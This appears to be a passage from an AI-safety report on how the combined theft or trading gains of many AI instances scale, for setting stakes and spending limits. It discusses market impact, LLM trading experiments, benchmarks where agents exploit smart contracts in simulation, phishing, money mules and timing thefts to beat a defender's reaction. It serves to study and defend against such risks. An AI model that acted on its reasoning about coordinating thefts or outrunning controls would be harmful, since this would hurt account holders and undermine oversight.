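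The strongest evidence comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which studied every account that traded liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. Large investors split their orders into many small ones, and account records show which ones belong together, while public data don't. Sato and Kanazawa joined each trader's consecutive orders in the same direction and measured how far the price moved. They then estimated the exponent that relates price movement to total order size. An exponent of 1 would mean that impact is proportional to size, and 0.5 would mean that it grows with the square root of size. Estimating it separately for each stock in two periods gave 2,299 estimates, with an average of 0.489. When they simulated a market with an exponent of exactly 0.5, the estimates had the same average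 and almost the same spread, so most of the variation between stocks was probably sampling noise. The average exponent for 1,293 active traders was 0.493.

These results concern single traders, whereas many instances might trade through separate accounts. Maitrier and colleagues tested a similar case with data from the same exchange by shuffling the traders' identities and building artificial large orders out of different traders' purchases and sales. These orders followed the same square-root law. A hundred instances should therefore move the price about as far as one trader who buys the same total. Dividing an order among them would help them get around position limits but would not make the shares cheaper.

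If *m* is the mispricing as a percentage of the price and everyone pays the final price, the most profitable total is

*Q* = (4/9) × (*m*/(*Yσ*))² × *V*.

At that point the price has moved two-thirds of the way to the true value. The $100 share has a mispricing of 1%, a volatility of 2% and daily trading of a million shares. With *Y* at 0.84, Sato and Kanazawa's average across stocks, the best total is about 157,000 shares, nearly 16% of a day's trading, and the gain is about $52,000. If the instances buy gradually and pay the lower prices along the way, the best total rises to about 354,000 shares and the gain to $118,000.

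If each instance can buy at most 10,000 shares and all pay the final price, one instance earns about $8,300 and ten together earn $47,000. Sixteen instances come close to the maximum, and 36 lose money. The instances' total gains fall below the sum of what they would earn separately sooner than in the linear example, because even the first instance moves the price by 17 cents. For very small orders, however, Sato and Kanazawa expect price impact to be proportional to order size.

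The constant *Y* is less certain than the exponent. It averaged 1.5 across traders, and with that value the maximum gain in the example would be only about $16,000. Estimating the gain for a particular market requires measuring *Y* there.

### Automated exchanges

On many blockchain exchanges, a program with a fixed pricing formula takes the place of human dealers. One common formula is the *constant-product* rule. A pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars, and the program sets prices so that *x* × *y* stays the same after every trade. Ignoring fees, someone who sells *s* tokens to the pool receives

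*y* × *s*/(*x* + *s*) dollars.

The fraction *s*/(*x* + *s*) is always less than one, so sellers can never take out all the dollars, however many tokens they bring.

Suppose that the pool holds a million tokens and $1 million, and that each instance sells 100,000 tokens that cost it nothing. One instance would receive $90,909, ten would receive a total of $500,000, a hundred $909,091 and a thousand $990,099. The program fills orders one at a time, so earlier sellers receive much more than later ones. The first receives $90,909, the tenth $26,316 and the hundredth $834. The combined gains saturate, but they don't turn into losses, because the sellers have no other use for the tokens.

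If the tokens can be sold elsewhere, the limit is tighter. Suppose the pool price is $1 but the token is worth $0.64. Sellers can profit until the pool price falls to $0.64, after they sell 250,000 tokens. They receive $200,000 for tokens worth $160,000, so the total gain is $40,000, whether one instance or a thousand made the sales. Anyone who sells after that receives less than the tokens are worth.

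The limit applies to one pool with a given amount of money in it. Investors may add more, and other pools may trade the same token. The limit also depends on the program working as intended, since a bug could let a thief empty the pool without selling anything.

### Racing to use the same secret

So far *b* and *Y* have been fixed, but professional dealers adjust their prices when they suspect that a buyer knows something. Albert Kyle's 1985 model, the standard account of trading on private information, includes this reaction. One trader knows what an asset is worth. Others, called noise traders, trade for unrelated reasons. The dealers see only the sum of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that sum.

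Vives (2009) explains in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* that the informed trader in this model must balance present against future profit. Buying heavily at the start earns more immediately, but it reveals the trader's information and makes later trades less profitable, so the trader buys gradually. When trading is continuous, the information enters the price at a steady rate, and the price reaches the true value only at the end of trading.

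*Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) showed that when several traders know the same secret, they all trade aggressively from the start, because a trader who waits leaves the profit to the others. Their orders quickly reveal most of the secret. As the time between rounds of trading shrinks towards zero, the price immediately reflects everything they know, leaving almost nothing to earn.

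Even in a single round, rivals earn less in total than one trader would alone. Tran and Yu's formulas for Kyle's model imply that *n* equally informed rivals together earn 2√*n*/(*n* + 1) times as much as one. Two rivals together earn 94% of the lone trader's gain, ten earn 57% and a hundred earn 20%. If price impact were fixed, ten would earn 33% and a hundred would earn 4%. The total falls more slowly in Kyle's model because dealers who expect many informed orders raise the price less for each share.

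The result depends on the rivals having the same information. Vives describes a later model by Foster and Viswanathan in which each trader knows something different. Prices then reveal less, and traders may wait to learn from one another's orders. Economists used this model for decades before Choi and Larsen (2026) proved, in *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*, that it always has an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no trader gains by departing alone).

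Copies of a model that have all read the same stolen document resemble Holden and Subrahmanyam's traders. If they compete, they will probably use up the document's value within moments. Copies that have each read a different customer's files are more like Foster and Viswanathan's traders. If one owner directs all the copies, they can behave like Kyle's single trader and buy slowly. When the copies share the same document or the same owner, adding more of them lets the group take no more than one well-funded trader could.

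### Experiments with AI traders

Tran and Yu put language models into a version of Kyle's market. In each period, every model learned the asset's value and placed an order, and a program set the price from the sum of all orders. The program kept the price impact fixed at the level theory predicts for rivals who calculate well, and the models were not told that level in their instructions.

Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, behaved much like the careless copies. Without step-by-step reasoning, it earned 70% of the best possible profit when it traded alone. Two copies earned 29% of what rivals that calculated well would have earned, and three copies lost about as much as such rivals would have gained. As a share of the best profit for a lone trader, total profit was roughly 70% for one copy, 27% for two and −85% for three. The margins of error are wide, but three copies clearly lost money.

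The AI traders lost profit because their orders were too large. In theory, a trader should place an order 29% smaller with one rival than when trading alone, but Qwen3-8B placed larger orders when it had a rival. Tran and Yu traced this to the wording of the instructions. Telling the model that others might know the value raised its orders, even when nobody else knew it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which reasoned before it traded, did what the theory recommends. Its average orders with no rivals, one rival and two rivals were 2.00, 1.41 and 1.14, compared with 2.00, 1.41 and 1.15 in theory. Its profits were about 90% of the benchmark in each case. In theory, going from one trader to three should reduce the total gain by only 13%, and the profit figures are too noisy to show a difference of that size. GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller OpenAI model, ordered about half as much with either one or two rivals as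 it did alone.

The weaker models also adjusted poorly to market depth. When Tran and Yu quadrupled the amount of noise trading, the market became deeper, so a lone trader should have quadrupled its order. Models without step-by-step reasoning increased theirs by at most about half. In the shallowest of these markets, two copies of Qwen3-8B lost more than four times what competent rivals would have earned.

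The opposite error can make copies look as if they are coordinating. Tran and Yu trained copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by having them trade against one another. The copies settled on ordering exactly the number given in the instructions as the asset's value. In a deep market, this was less than rivals would normally order, and it earned the copies 15% more than the benchmark for rivals, about as much as a coordinated pair would earn. Yet neither copy reacted when the researchers made the other trade more. In a market half as deep, copies trained the same way earned only 30% of the benchmark. So a designer can't assume that instances will earn the lower, competitive total just because they have no plan to coordinate.

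In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) studied a market that limits traders' combined profit. Three agents, often copies of one model, bet on a yes-or-no question by trading with an automated market maker, whose pricing formula belongs to the same family as the constant-product rule. If the price starts at 0.5, the formula implies that the traders can take at most about £69 in total from the market maker, however many of them there are. More capable agents earned more, but an agent's profit fell as the average capability of its group rose, as one would expect if capable rivals leave less profit for the others.

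Each of Galanis's agents knew only part of the answer and had to infer the rest from the others' trades. In the two easier versions of the task, the price in the typical market ended very close to the right answer, so almost no profit remained to take. In the hardest version, the price stayed at 0.5, and newer models that Galanis tested in April 2026 did no better overall. So the race that Holden and Subrahmanyam describe may not happen when the instances have to work out the secret together, and some of the profit may remain for whoever works it out later.

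Galanis's experimental markets had only three traders, and Tran and Yu's had at most five. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) notes that earlier studies of learning algorithms in financial markets usually had fewer than ten, and presents a model with a hundred. It also reports that, in one earlier model, algorithms kept prices above the competitive level only when there were fewer than five of them. For thousands of instances, the evidence comes from the theory of price impact and from records of large orders placed by people.

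### What the formulas leave out

The cap applies to each market separately. In the linear example with position limits, a thousand instances that coordinate in one market can earn $250,000. If they split evenly across twenty unrelated markets with the same mispricing and depth, they earn $5 million. With a thousand such markets and one instance in each, they earn $9.9 million, and the gains are additive again. A single secret can also be useful in several markets, since news about one company often affects the shares of its suppliers and competitors.

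Spreading purchases over time can also raise the cap. Maitrier and colleagues found that the impact of an order fades after the trade, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the information stays secret for two weeks, a coordinated group of 160 instances could have 16 buy on each of ten trading days. Under the square-root law, they would earn ten times the one-day gain of $52,000 if the price returned to $100 every morning, but they would earn less than that because some of the impact would remain. Competing copies could not wait that long, because each would expect the others to buy first.

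The formulas are least reliable for the largest orders. Most of the large orders that Maitrier and colleagues reconstructed were between 0.1% and 1% of a day's trading, and orders of 10% were relatively rare. The best total for the 1% mispricing already exceeds 10%. For a secret worth 5% of the price, the best total would be nearly four days' trading, and the Tokyo data are of little use at that size. The square-root law also describes average behavior, and dealers can withdraw when trading becomes disorderly. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, which Aldridge describes, fast automated traders amplified a sudden fall in US share prices as willing buyers disappeared. If sellers disappeared in the same way when thousands of instances tried to buy at once, the instances would pay more than the law predicts and earn less.

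## What happens when instances go for the same target or need the same way to cash out?

In a market, each extra buyer makes a stolen secret slightly less valuable. Other thefts have harder limits. The target may hold a fixed sum, many instances may find the same way in, or they may all depend on the same few people to turn what they steal into spendable money.

### Targets that can be emptied once

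Suppose 1,000 instances have the login to an account holding $200,000, and any of them can transfer the whole balance. *V(n)* is then $200,000 however many defect. As with other saturating gains, the average gain per defector is highest when only one defects, so each instance needs a stake of $200,000, even if defectors are certain to forfeit it. The owners would have to lock up $200 million to protect $200,000. It would be much cheaper to give the login to a single instance, or to limit each instance to transferring $1,000, which would reduce the total stakes to $1 million.

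If instances going for the same target all defect at once, all but one lose what they staked and gain nothing, just like the surplus instances when too many try to cash out the same way. That prospect won't deter an instance that expects the others to stay honest.

An attempt can also fail. If each of *n* instances succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, their expected total gain from a prize *W* is *W*(1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ). With *q* at 10%, the expected total from the account is $20,000 for one instance, about $130,000 for ten and about $199,000 for fifty.

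### Finding the same flaw

Attackers often have to find a flaw in some software before they can take anything. A flaw that ten members of a group find is worth no more to the group than a flaw that one member finds. Suppose a program has *M* flaws and each instance finds any given flaw with probability *q*. One instance misses that flaw with probability 1 − *q*, and if the searches are independent, all *n* instances miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The expected number of distinct flaws they find is therefore

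*M*(1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ).

If there are *M* flaws and each instance independently has a chance *q* of finding each one, the *n*th instance adds *Mq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹ new flaws on average. With 20 flaws and *q* at 10%, the first instance finds two on average, and the tenth adds about 0.8.

Copies of one model probably don't search independently. They have the same training, so they tend to notice and overlook the same things. Suppose the model can recognize only eight of the 20 flaws, and each copy finds each of those eight with probability 25%. One copy still finds two flaws on average, but *n* copies together find 8(1 − 0.75ⁿ).

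| Instances | Sum of separate finds | Distinct flaws, independent searchers | Distinct flaws, copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 13.0 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 19.9 | 8.0 |

Testing one copy would not distinguish the last two columns. The number of flaws the copies find levels off sooner, at eight instead of 20. In the extreme case, where every copy finds the same two flaws, the second copy adds nothing.

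Whether coordination helps depends on why an instance misses a flaw. If it misses 90% of the flaws because it has time to read only a tenth of the program, ten instances can each read a different tenth and together find all 20. Their gains add up until they have covered the whole program. If it misses a flaw because the model doesn't recognize it, dividing the work doesn't help, and the group would need a different model to find it.

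### The rising cost of the next flaw

Some flaws are much easier to find than others. If each instance finds flaw *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of distinct flaws that *n* instances find is the sum of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ over all the flaws. Suppose the probability is 1 in 10 for one flaw, 1 in 100 for the next, 1 in 1,000 for the next and so on. Ten instances then find 0.8 flaws on average, a hundred find 1.7 and a thousand find 2.7. Finding each additional flaw takes ten times as many instances as finding the one before.

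Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, observed this pattern in practice. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes, which often point to flaws. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate the effect of adding machines, they assumed that twice as many machines would generate inputs twice as fast and rescaled their recorded times accordingly, rather than running larger groups. This ignores the extra work of keeping the machines synchronized, so the estimates favor large groups.

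On that assumption, 512 machines would take less than a minute to reproduce 166 crashes that took one machine nearly six hours. For new flaws, however, each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of discoveries, so finding flaws at a steady rate would require exponentially more machines. In one illustration, Google runs its fuzzers on 2.5 million machines instead of 25,000 for a month, finds five new critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzers on 5 million machines for a month would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another.

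A search can also look exhausted when it isn't. When Böhme and Falk fuzzed libxml2, a library that reads structured documents, progress at first followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. When they let the fuzzer run for much longer, progress jumped to a second, steeper line.

Language models don't search at random, so they may not face the same difficulty. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models searchers that differ in creativity, meaning how well they keep finding flaws once the easy ones are gone. In these models, the simplest fuzzers find almost nothing after a few months, while more creative searchers still find new flaws ten years later. This is a reason to expect that flaws won't run out soon. But the rate of discovery still falls over time, so doubling the search effort wouldn't double the number of flaws found.

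*UltraFuzz* (2020) also challenges Böhme and Falk's results. Each of its fuzzers took a new task from a shared queue whenever it finished one, and the group's speedup was greater than the number of fuzzers in it. If AI searchers can share their progress as efficiently, gains could compound for a small group trying to find a flaw before someone fixes it, though a larger group would still run out of flaws it could find.

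### SCONE-bench

The number of flaws AI agents find is a poor guide to how much money they can steal. Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured the money directly in a 2025 project with Anthropic. They studied smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds without human involvement. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 real contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent gets a simulated copy of the blockchain as it was before the attack and has an hour to steal as much as it can. Its score is the value of the simulated funds it steals.

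Between them, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts, for a total of $550.1 million. Some models' training data may have included accounts of the attacks, so Xiao and colleagues also looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of these, about 56%, for at most $4.6 million.

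Two flaws accounted for 92% of that value. The other 17 added only about $370,000. Revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time and had no meaningful correlation with any measure of the exploit's complexity. For a group of instances, the total in dollars can therefore level off well before the number of flaws found does, because once someone has found the two most valuable flaws, hundreds more searchers have little left to take.

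Thoroughness also affected how much a model took. On one of the two big flaws, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 went on to attack every other target that shared the flaw. A group of less thorough copies might divide those targets among themselves and get the larger sum that one copy of the more thorough model can get alone.

Xiao and colleagues gave the models up to eight attempts at each contract and kept the best result. This is close to measuring *V(n)* for copies that work separately on a target they can empty only once. Additional attempts raised the total less for the newest models than for those of a year earlier, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the newer models reaching the best attack in fewer tries. The formula for distinct flaws implies the same pattern, since a second instance adds 90% as much as the first when *q* is 10% but only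 40% as much when *q* is 60%. A better model therefore raises a lone defector's gain, and with it the required stake, but each additional copy adds less relative to the first.

Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, to see whether agents could find unreported ones. Each model found two flaws, worth $3,694. These were almost certainly the same two, because Xiao and colleagues describe only two flaws in all, and GPT-5's average revenue of $1,847 per exploit accounts for the whole $3,694. The two models, though built by different companies, therefore took no more together than either would have taken alone.

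Duplicating a scan can turn a profit into a loss. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476 and found flaws worth $3,694, a profit of $218. If a second copy had scanned the same contracts at the same price and found the same flaws, the two would have spent $6,952 to take the same $3,694, a loss of $3,258.

Other people were also looking for flaws. An anonymous rescuer recovered the money at risk from the first flaw and returned it to its owners, and a real attacker exploited the second four days after the agents found it, taking about $1,000. The first flaw was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it in October but would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was exposed. To cash out, the agents would have sold their tokens on automated exchanges, where the constant-product rule also limits the proceeds.

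### What later models have done

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues repeated the test that May on 12 contracts whose exploits became public after January 1. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, the total had doubled about every three weeks, and Cheng and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau.

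This growth came from better models, so it is consistent with diminishing returns from more copies of the same model. Mythos Preview had no contracts left to exploit, so extra copies could at most have taken more money from the same 12. The weaker models' results show how shared blind spots limit the gains. In eight attempts each, none of them exploited one particular contract, and only one of them exploited a certain other contract. A different model exploited both, though eight more attempts by the weaker models might also have worked.

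*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 541 real incidents and shows the same concentration of value. The median theft was $49,000, but the mean was $2.1 million, and the largest, at $513 million, made up nearly half of the total. In 200 cases where the agents were told which function was faulty, GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case. GPT-5.4 took only $25.3 million, mostly because it did worse on a few rich contracts, even though it recovered almost the same share of the original attacker's profit in the average case (43%, against 44% for GPT-5.5).

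Other tests suggest that finding a flaw may be easier than exploiting it. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) concluded from a benchmark of 117 curated flaws that discovery was the main bottleneck. But in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested agents on 22 real incidents that happened after the models' release. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the five agents that attempted the attacks completed one. Those models dated from February 2026 or earlier, and the agents had to assemble the necessary tokens themselves, whereas the original SCONE-bench gave each agent a million. Mythos Preview's perfect result three months later may therefore be partly due to the easier setup as well as to a stronger model.

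Peng and colleagues' results also show how much different agents overlap in the flaws they detect. Six of the 22 flaws were each detected by at least seven of the eight agents tested. If each agent had independently detected 65% of the flaws, we would expect fewer than four to be detected that widely, and most of the agents did worse than 65%. Agents built on different models evidently find the same flaws easy. Copies of a single model should overlap at least as much, though Peng and colleagues did not measure that.

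### Phishing as an overused commons

Many thieves can target the same few victims. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) looks at phishing, which means tricking people into revealing passwords, usually with fake messages from a bank or an employer. It compares phishers to fishermen on an open sea, where each one's catch leaves less for the others and nobody can keep the others out.

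In their model, *X* is the pool of money that phishers could steal. Without phishing, the pool would grow at a rate *f(X)*, which is zero when the pool is empty or full. Each stolen dollar removes at least one dollar from the pool, and probably more, because victims become careful with the rest of their money. If *m* is the number of dollars removed for each dollar stolen, phishers can take *f(X)*/*m* a year indefinitely. More phishing shrinks the pool, so as phishing increases, the amount phishers can sustainably steal each year rises to a peak and then falls to zero.

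In a hypothetical curve of this kind, *n* instances phishing all year take in a total of $4,000 × *n* × (1 − *n*/10,000).

| Instances | Total per year | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3.6 million | $3,600 |
| 5,000 | $10 million | $2,000 |
| 9,000 | $3.6 million | $400 |
| 9,900 | $396,000 | $40 |

Suppose an instance costs $400 a year to run. Independent owners will keep adding instances as long as the average instance steals more than that, until there are 9,000 and the owners together spend as much as they steal. A single owner of all the instances would stop at 4,500 and make a profit of $8.1 million. If the cost per instance falls to $40, independent owners expand to 9,900 instances, and the total they steal falls by 89%. This illustrates Herley and Florêncio's conclusion that phishers earn less in total as phishing becomes easier.

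The curve describes years of sustained effort, while *V(n)* describes a single period. If ten thousand instances all started phishing on the same morning, the pool would be full, with no damage from earlier years, and they could take only what it contained. In a sudden mass defection, the pool therefore behaves more like the till in the earlier example, and the total taken levels off without falling.

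Herley and Florêncio support the model by arguing that phishers earn little. Widely quoted loss estimates came from surveys where, in all but one, so few people reported being phished that the margin of error exceeded the estimate. A few large claims could also dominate the result. In one US government survey of identity theft, including a single doubtful report of a $485,000 loss would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. Two studies measured behavior directly. One used browser records and found that 0.4% of users were phished each year, and the other used the logs of phishing sites and found 0.34%.

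Herley and Florêncio assume that 0.37% of 165 million US users reveal a password each year, and that half of those users have an account compromised and lose $200 each. That puts total losses at $61 million a year, a fiftieth of a leading survey estimate. They warn that their estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Another study had counted 113,000 participants in an underground market. Split among them, $61 million would come to about $540 each.

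This evidence supports the claim that the average phisher earned little. It doesn't show that total revenue fell as phishing increased, since nobody had measured both over time. Herley and Florêncio consider the objection that phishers might still be on the rising part of the curve. They reply that newcomers would keep arriving as long as phishing paid better than the alternatives, and that two-thirds of the population had already received phishing emails. *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (Schneier, 2012) quotes with approval an essay that extends the argument to cybercrime generally, in which a few people do well and most struggle.

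### Money mules

The same two researchers later argued that passwords aren't the scarce resource. Under US rules, a bank must usually reimburse a customer whose money someone transfers without permission. Banks can afford this because they can reverse most transfers that require only a password. A thief therefore needs a way to make the money irretrievable, usually a *money mule*, who often believes the job is legitimate. The mule receives the stolen money, sends it on by a method the bank can't reverse and keeps a commission.

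Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, work through a theft of $9,000. The mule keeps $900 and sends the thief $8,100. When the victim complains, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who is then $8,100 in debt, so the thief's money in effect comes from the mule.

Suppose 100 mules are available, each can handle one such transfer, and each AI instance steals the passwords to ten well-funded accounts. The total gain from *n* instances is then $8,100 times 10*n* or 100, whichever is smaller. One instance takes $81,000, and ten take $810,000. A thousand also take $810,000, or $810 each, and have 9,900 passwords they can't use. In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley (2016) draw the corresponding lesson for banks, that a small reduction in password theft doesn't reduce fraud at all while mules are the bottleneck. Similarly,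 halving the instances from a thousand to 500 wouldn't change the total.

The evidence for a shortage of mules comes partly from industry. A Cisco report put the ratio of stolen credentials to mule capacity at up to 10,000 to 1. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most made only one transfer. A single network of infected computers was stealing about 300,000 bank passwords a year, so using them all would have taken about 300,000 mules. Sellers also asked for no more than about 5% of an account's balance in return for its password. They would probably have asked for more if stealing passwords were the difficult part.

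Asking prices are weak evidence, as Florêncio and Herley acknowledge, because nobody had observed a completed sale and many offers were probably fraudulent. Known thefts are better evidence. In five thefts they list from small businesses and a charity, thieves took about $5 million, of which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million. Their argument covers only the bank accounts of US consumers around 2010.

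Nobody can reverse a transfer on most blockchains, so a thief who steals cryptocurrency doesn't need a mule to keep the transfer from being reversed. But the ledger is public, and an exchange that recognizes stolen coins can refuse to pay dollars for them. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a blockchain trading service. For a theft of that size, finding someone to exchange the coins may be harder than taking them. Xiao et al. and Cheng et al. both convert stolen coins at the day's market rate, so their totals measure what agents could remove from contracts and may overstate what a thief could spend.

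### Could AI raise the limits?

These limits depend on circumstances that AI might change. Better messages could fool people who recognize today's phishing, which would enlarge the pool of victims. In the phishing example, doubling the pool doubles the amount stolen by any given number of instances. But if independent owners can add instances for $400 a year each, the number of instances grows from 9,000 to 9,500, and the total stolen rises only from $3.6 million to $3.8 million. If one owner controlled all the instances, yearly profit would rise from $8.1 million to about $18 million, so enlarging the pool matters far more when the instances are coordinated.

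AI could also increase the supply of money mules. Recruiting them mostly takes persuasion, and an instance can try to persuade thousands of people at once. Criminals have expanded the supply before. SecurityWeek describes accomplices who traveled abroad to open accounts and receive stolen money. But banks can freeze an account when they notice money passing straight through it, and they would have more reason to look if such cases increased. If each instance could still recruit ten mules of its own, the shortage would disappear, and the total gains would grow by $81,000 per instance until the instances ran out of accounts to steal from.

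That wouldn't raise the required stake if a lone instance could already reach ten mules, because the highest average was already $81,000. If a lone instance could previously reach only one, its gain would rise from $8,100 to $81,000, and a stake set at the old figure would be far too small. Some instances need no mules because a company already lets them send irreversible payments. A designer should assume that such an instance can keep whatever it can send.

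## When do the gains simply add up?

If a thousand AI assistants each pay bills from a different customer's bank account, and each steals from its own customer, their gains add up. In general, gains are additive if each instance has its own target, if the instances don't trade in the same market or rely on the same people to cash out, and if one theft makes the next neither easier nor harder. This holds even if some thefts fail. An instance with a 10% chance of taking $2,000 has an expected gain of $200, so a thousand such instances have a combined expected gain of $200,000.

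### Access limits as a ceiling

Payment companies already offer this kind of delegated access. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how a customer can give an agent access to a digital wallet. The agent asks to make a purchase, and if the customer approves, the agent receives a card or token that can be limited to a certain amount and merchant. Stripe's technical documentation, *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, lists a maximum amount and an expiry date for each token, which stops working once the agent has spent that amount.

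If no instance can spend more than its limit, a group can't take more than the sum of its members' limits. For example, 5,000 assistants with tokens that each allow $200 of spending can use them to take at most $1 million, even if they coordinate. The actual total will usually be lower, but the designer can calculate this maximum in advance without estimating the gains.

The limit has to apply to an instance's total spending. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between AI agents on blockchains, points out that rules for approving individual transactions don't track cumulative spending, so an agent can exceed the intended limit by making many valid payments. Thieves exploited a similar gap in Japan in May 2016. According to ATM Marketplace's *Japanese ATM heist* (2016), about 100 people used 1,600 counterfeit cards to make 14,000 withdrawals within two hours, each for the maximum of ¥100,000,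 and took ¥1.4 billion (nearly $13 million). They used each card almost nine times on average. A daily limit of ¥100,000 per card would have kept the total to at most ¥160 million.

Limits that are reasonable for each agent can add up to more than the owner can afford to lose. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to order up to $50,000 of supplies, at a company that can tolerate $250,000 of unhedged orders in a trading day. Together they could order $2.5 million. If each agent typically ordered $5,000 a day, the arrangement would look safe until one price alert or malicious instruction prompted all fifty to order the maximum.

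The paper proposes a shared ledger that counts each order before it goes through and blocks any that would take the total over the company's limit. If the agents could keep what they ordered, their combined gains would then saturate at $250,000. In a group of up to five, the average gain per agent would still be $50,000, so the ledger would reduce the possible loss but not the stake each agent needs.

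An agent may also pass work on to copies of itself. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that, under its rules, each agent in a chain of delegation has no more access and no more unspent budget than the one before it. So an attacker who takes over any agent in the chain can do only as much damage as that agent's access and budget allow. But if an agent hands work to ten copies at once and each inherits the same unspent $1,000, together they could spend $10,000 unless their spending counts toward one shared limit.

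### How reaction time makes simultaneity matter

Even when the targets are separate, one theft can alert the defender, who may then prevent later ones. Suppose a flaw lets each of 5,000 instances steal $2,000 from its own customer, and the defender closes the flaw ten hours after the first theft. If one instance steals each hour, ten succeed and take $20,000 in total. If all 5,000 steal at once, they take $10 million. Each successful theft still yields $2,000, but acting together lets the group reach the additive total before the defender can respond.

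More generally, if the instances carry out *r* thefts an hour, each worth *g*, and the defender needs *D* hours to close the flaw, the total gain is

*g* × min(*n*, *rD*).

"At once" therefore means within the reaction time. With ten hours available, 500 thefts an hour would reach all 5,000 accounts. Cutting the reaction time to five hours would halve the gain from stealing once an hour but make no difference to a group that finishes within a minute.

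A sudden burst may also be easier to notice. Suppose the twentieth theft triggers an automatic freeze on every account, which takes effect a minute later. At one theft an hour, the thieves get $40,000. If they spread 5,000 thefts evenly over one hour, about 83 more go through during that minute, and they get about $207,000. If they commit all 5,000 in the same second, they get $10 million. A delay of a few minutes before any large payment becomes final would stop most of these thefts, because the freeze would take effect first.

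The 2016 thieves in Japan seem to have chosen their target partly because they expected it to react slowly. In a report carried by Lincoln Daily News, a banking security consultant said the thieves had guessed that the fraud software wouldn't block the withdrawals automatically.

Stealing at the same time doesn't raise the thieves' average gain above $2,000, so under the average-gain rule the stake needs to be larger only if doing so makes each thief less likely to forfeit it.

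### The MOVEit thefts

In 2023 a criminal gang called Clop stole from many organizations within days by using one flaw in MOVEit, a program that companies and governments use to transfer files. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* reports that the thefts had begun by May 27 and that the software's maker released a fix on May 31. CMS (2023), the US agency that runs Medicare, gave roughly the same dates for the theft from one of its contractors. Lawfare notes that Clop often started its campaigns on public holidays, and this one started over the Memorial Day weekend.

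Clop had previously encrypted victims' files and demanded money to unlock them. In this campaign it only copied files and threatened to publish them. This gave the gang less leverage over each victim, but Emsisoft considers it likely that the gang made the change so that it could steal from as many organizations as possible before a fix appeared.

Emsisoft had counted 2,773 affected organizations and 95.8 million affected people by June 2024, but most of the organizations weren't separate targets. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 84% of the known victims were affected through other companies that handled their data, which leaves about 440 that the gang hit directly. GuidePoint Security's *The Economics of Clop’s Zero-Day Campaigns* says the gang broke into more than 250 MOVEit systems.

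Estimates of how much Clop made also vary. Coveware, a company that helps victims of extortion, estimated in *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) that Clop might earn $75 million to $100 million from "a small handful of victims". Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated more than $100 million, according to the news site The Record. GuidePoint Security confirmed only six payments, totaling at least $34.3 million.

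The confirmed payments average $137,000 per system across the 250 systems, but only six of the break-ins led to a confirmed payment. Someone who followed 50 of the 250 cases, chosen at random, would have had about a one-in-four chance of seeing none of those payments. When gains are this uneven, even a fairly large test can make an attack look worthless.

The thefts fit the additive case well, since copying one organization's files left everyone else's intact. It is harder to tell whether the ransoms also added up. Victims might be less willing to pay when thousands of others are in the same position, for example because they share advice or because the publicity harms each of them less. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid in several of Clop's campaigns. The table compares its estimates with the payments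 that GuidePoint Security could confirm.

| Campaign | Organizations affected | Share that paid, according to Coveware | Payments confirmed by GuidePoint Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2020–21 | 100 to more than 300 | about 25% | no figure |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | almost 20% | $5.3 million from 3 payments |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% | $34.3 million from 6 payments |
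| Cleo, 2024–25 | more than 350 | none seen | $12.4 million from 9 payments |
| Oracle EBS, 2025 | 234 claimed by Clop | no figure | $3 million from 1 payment |

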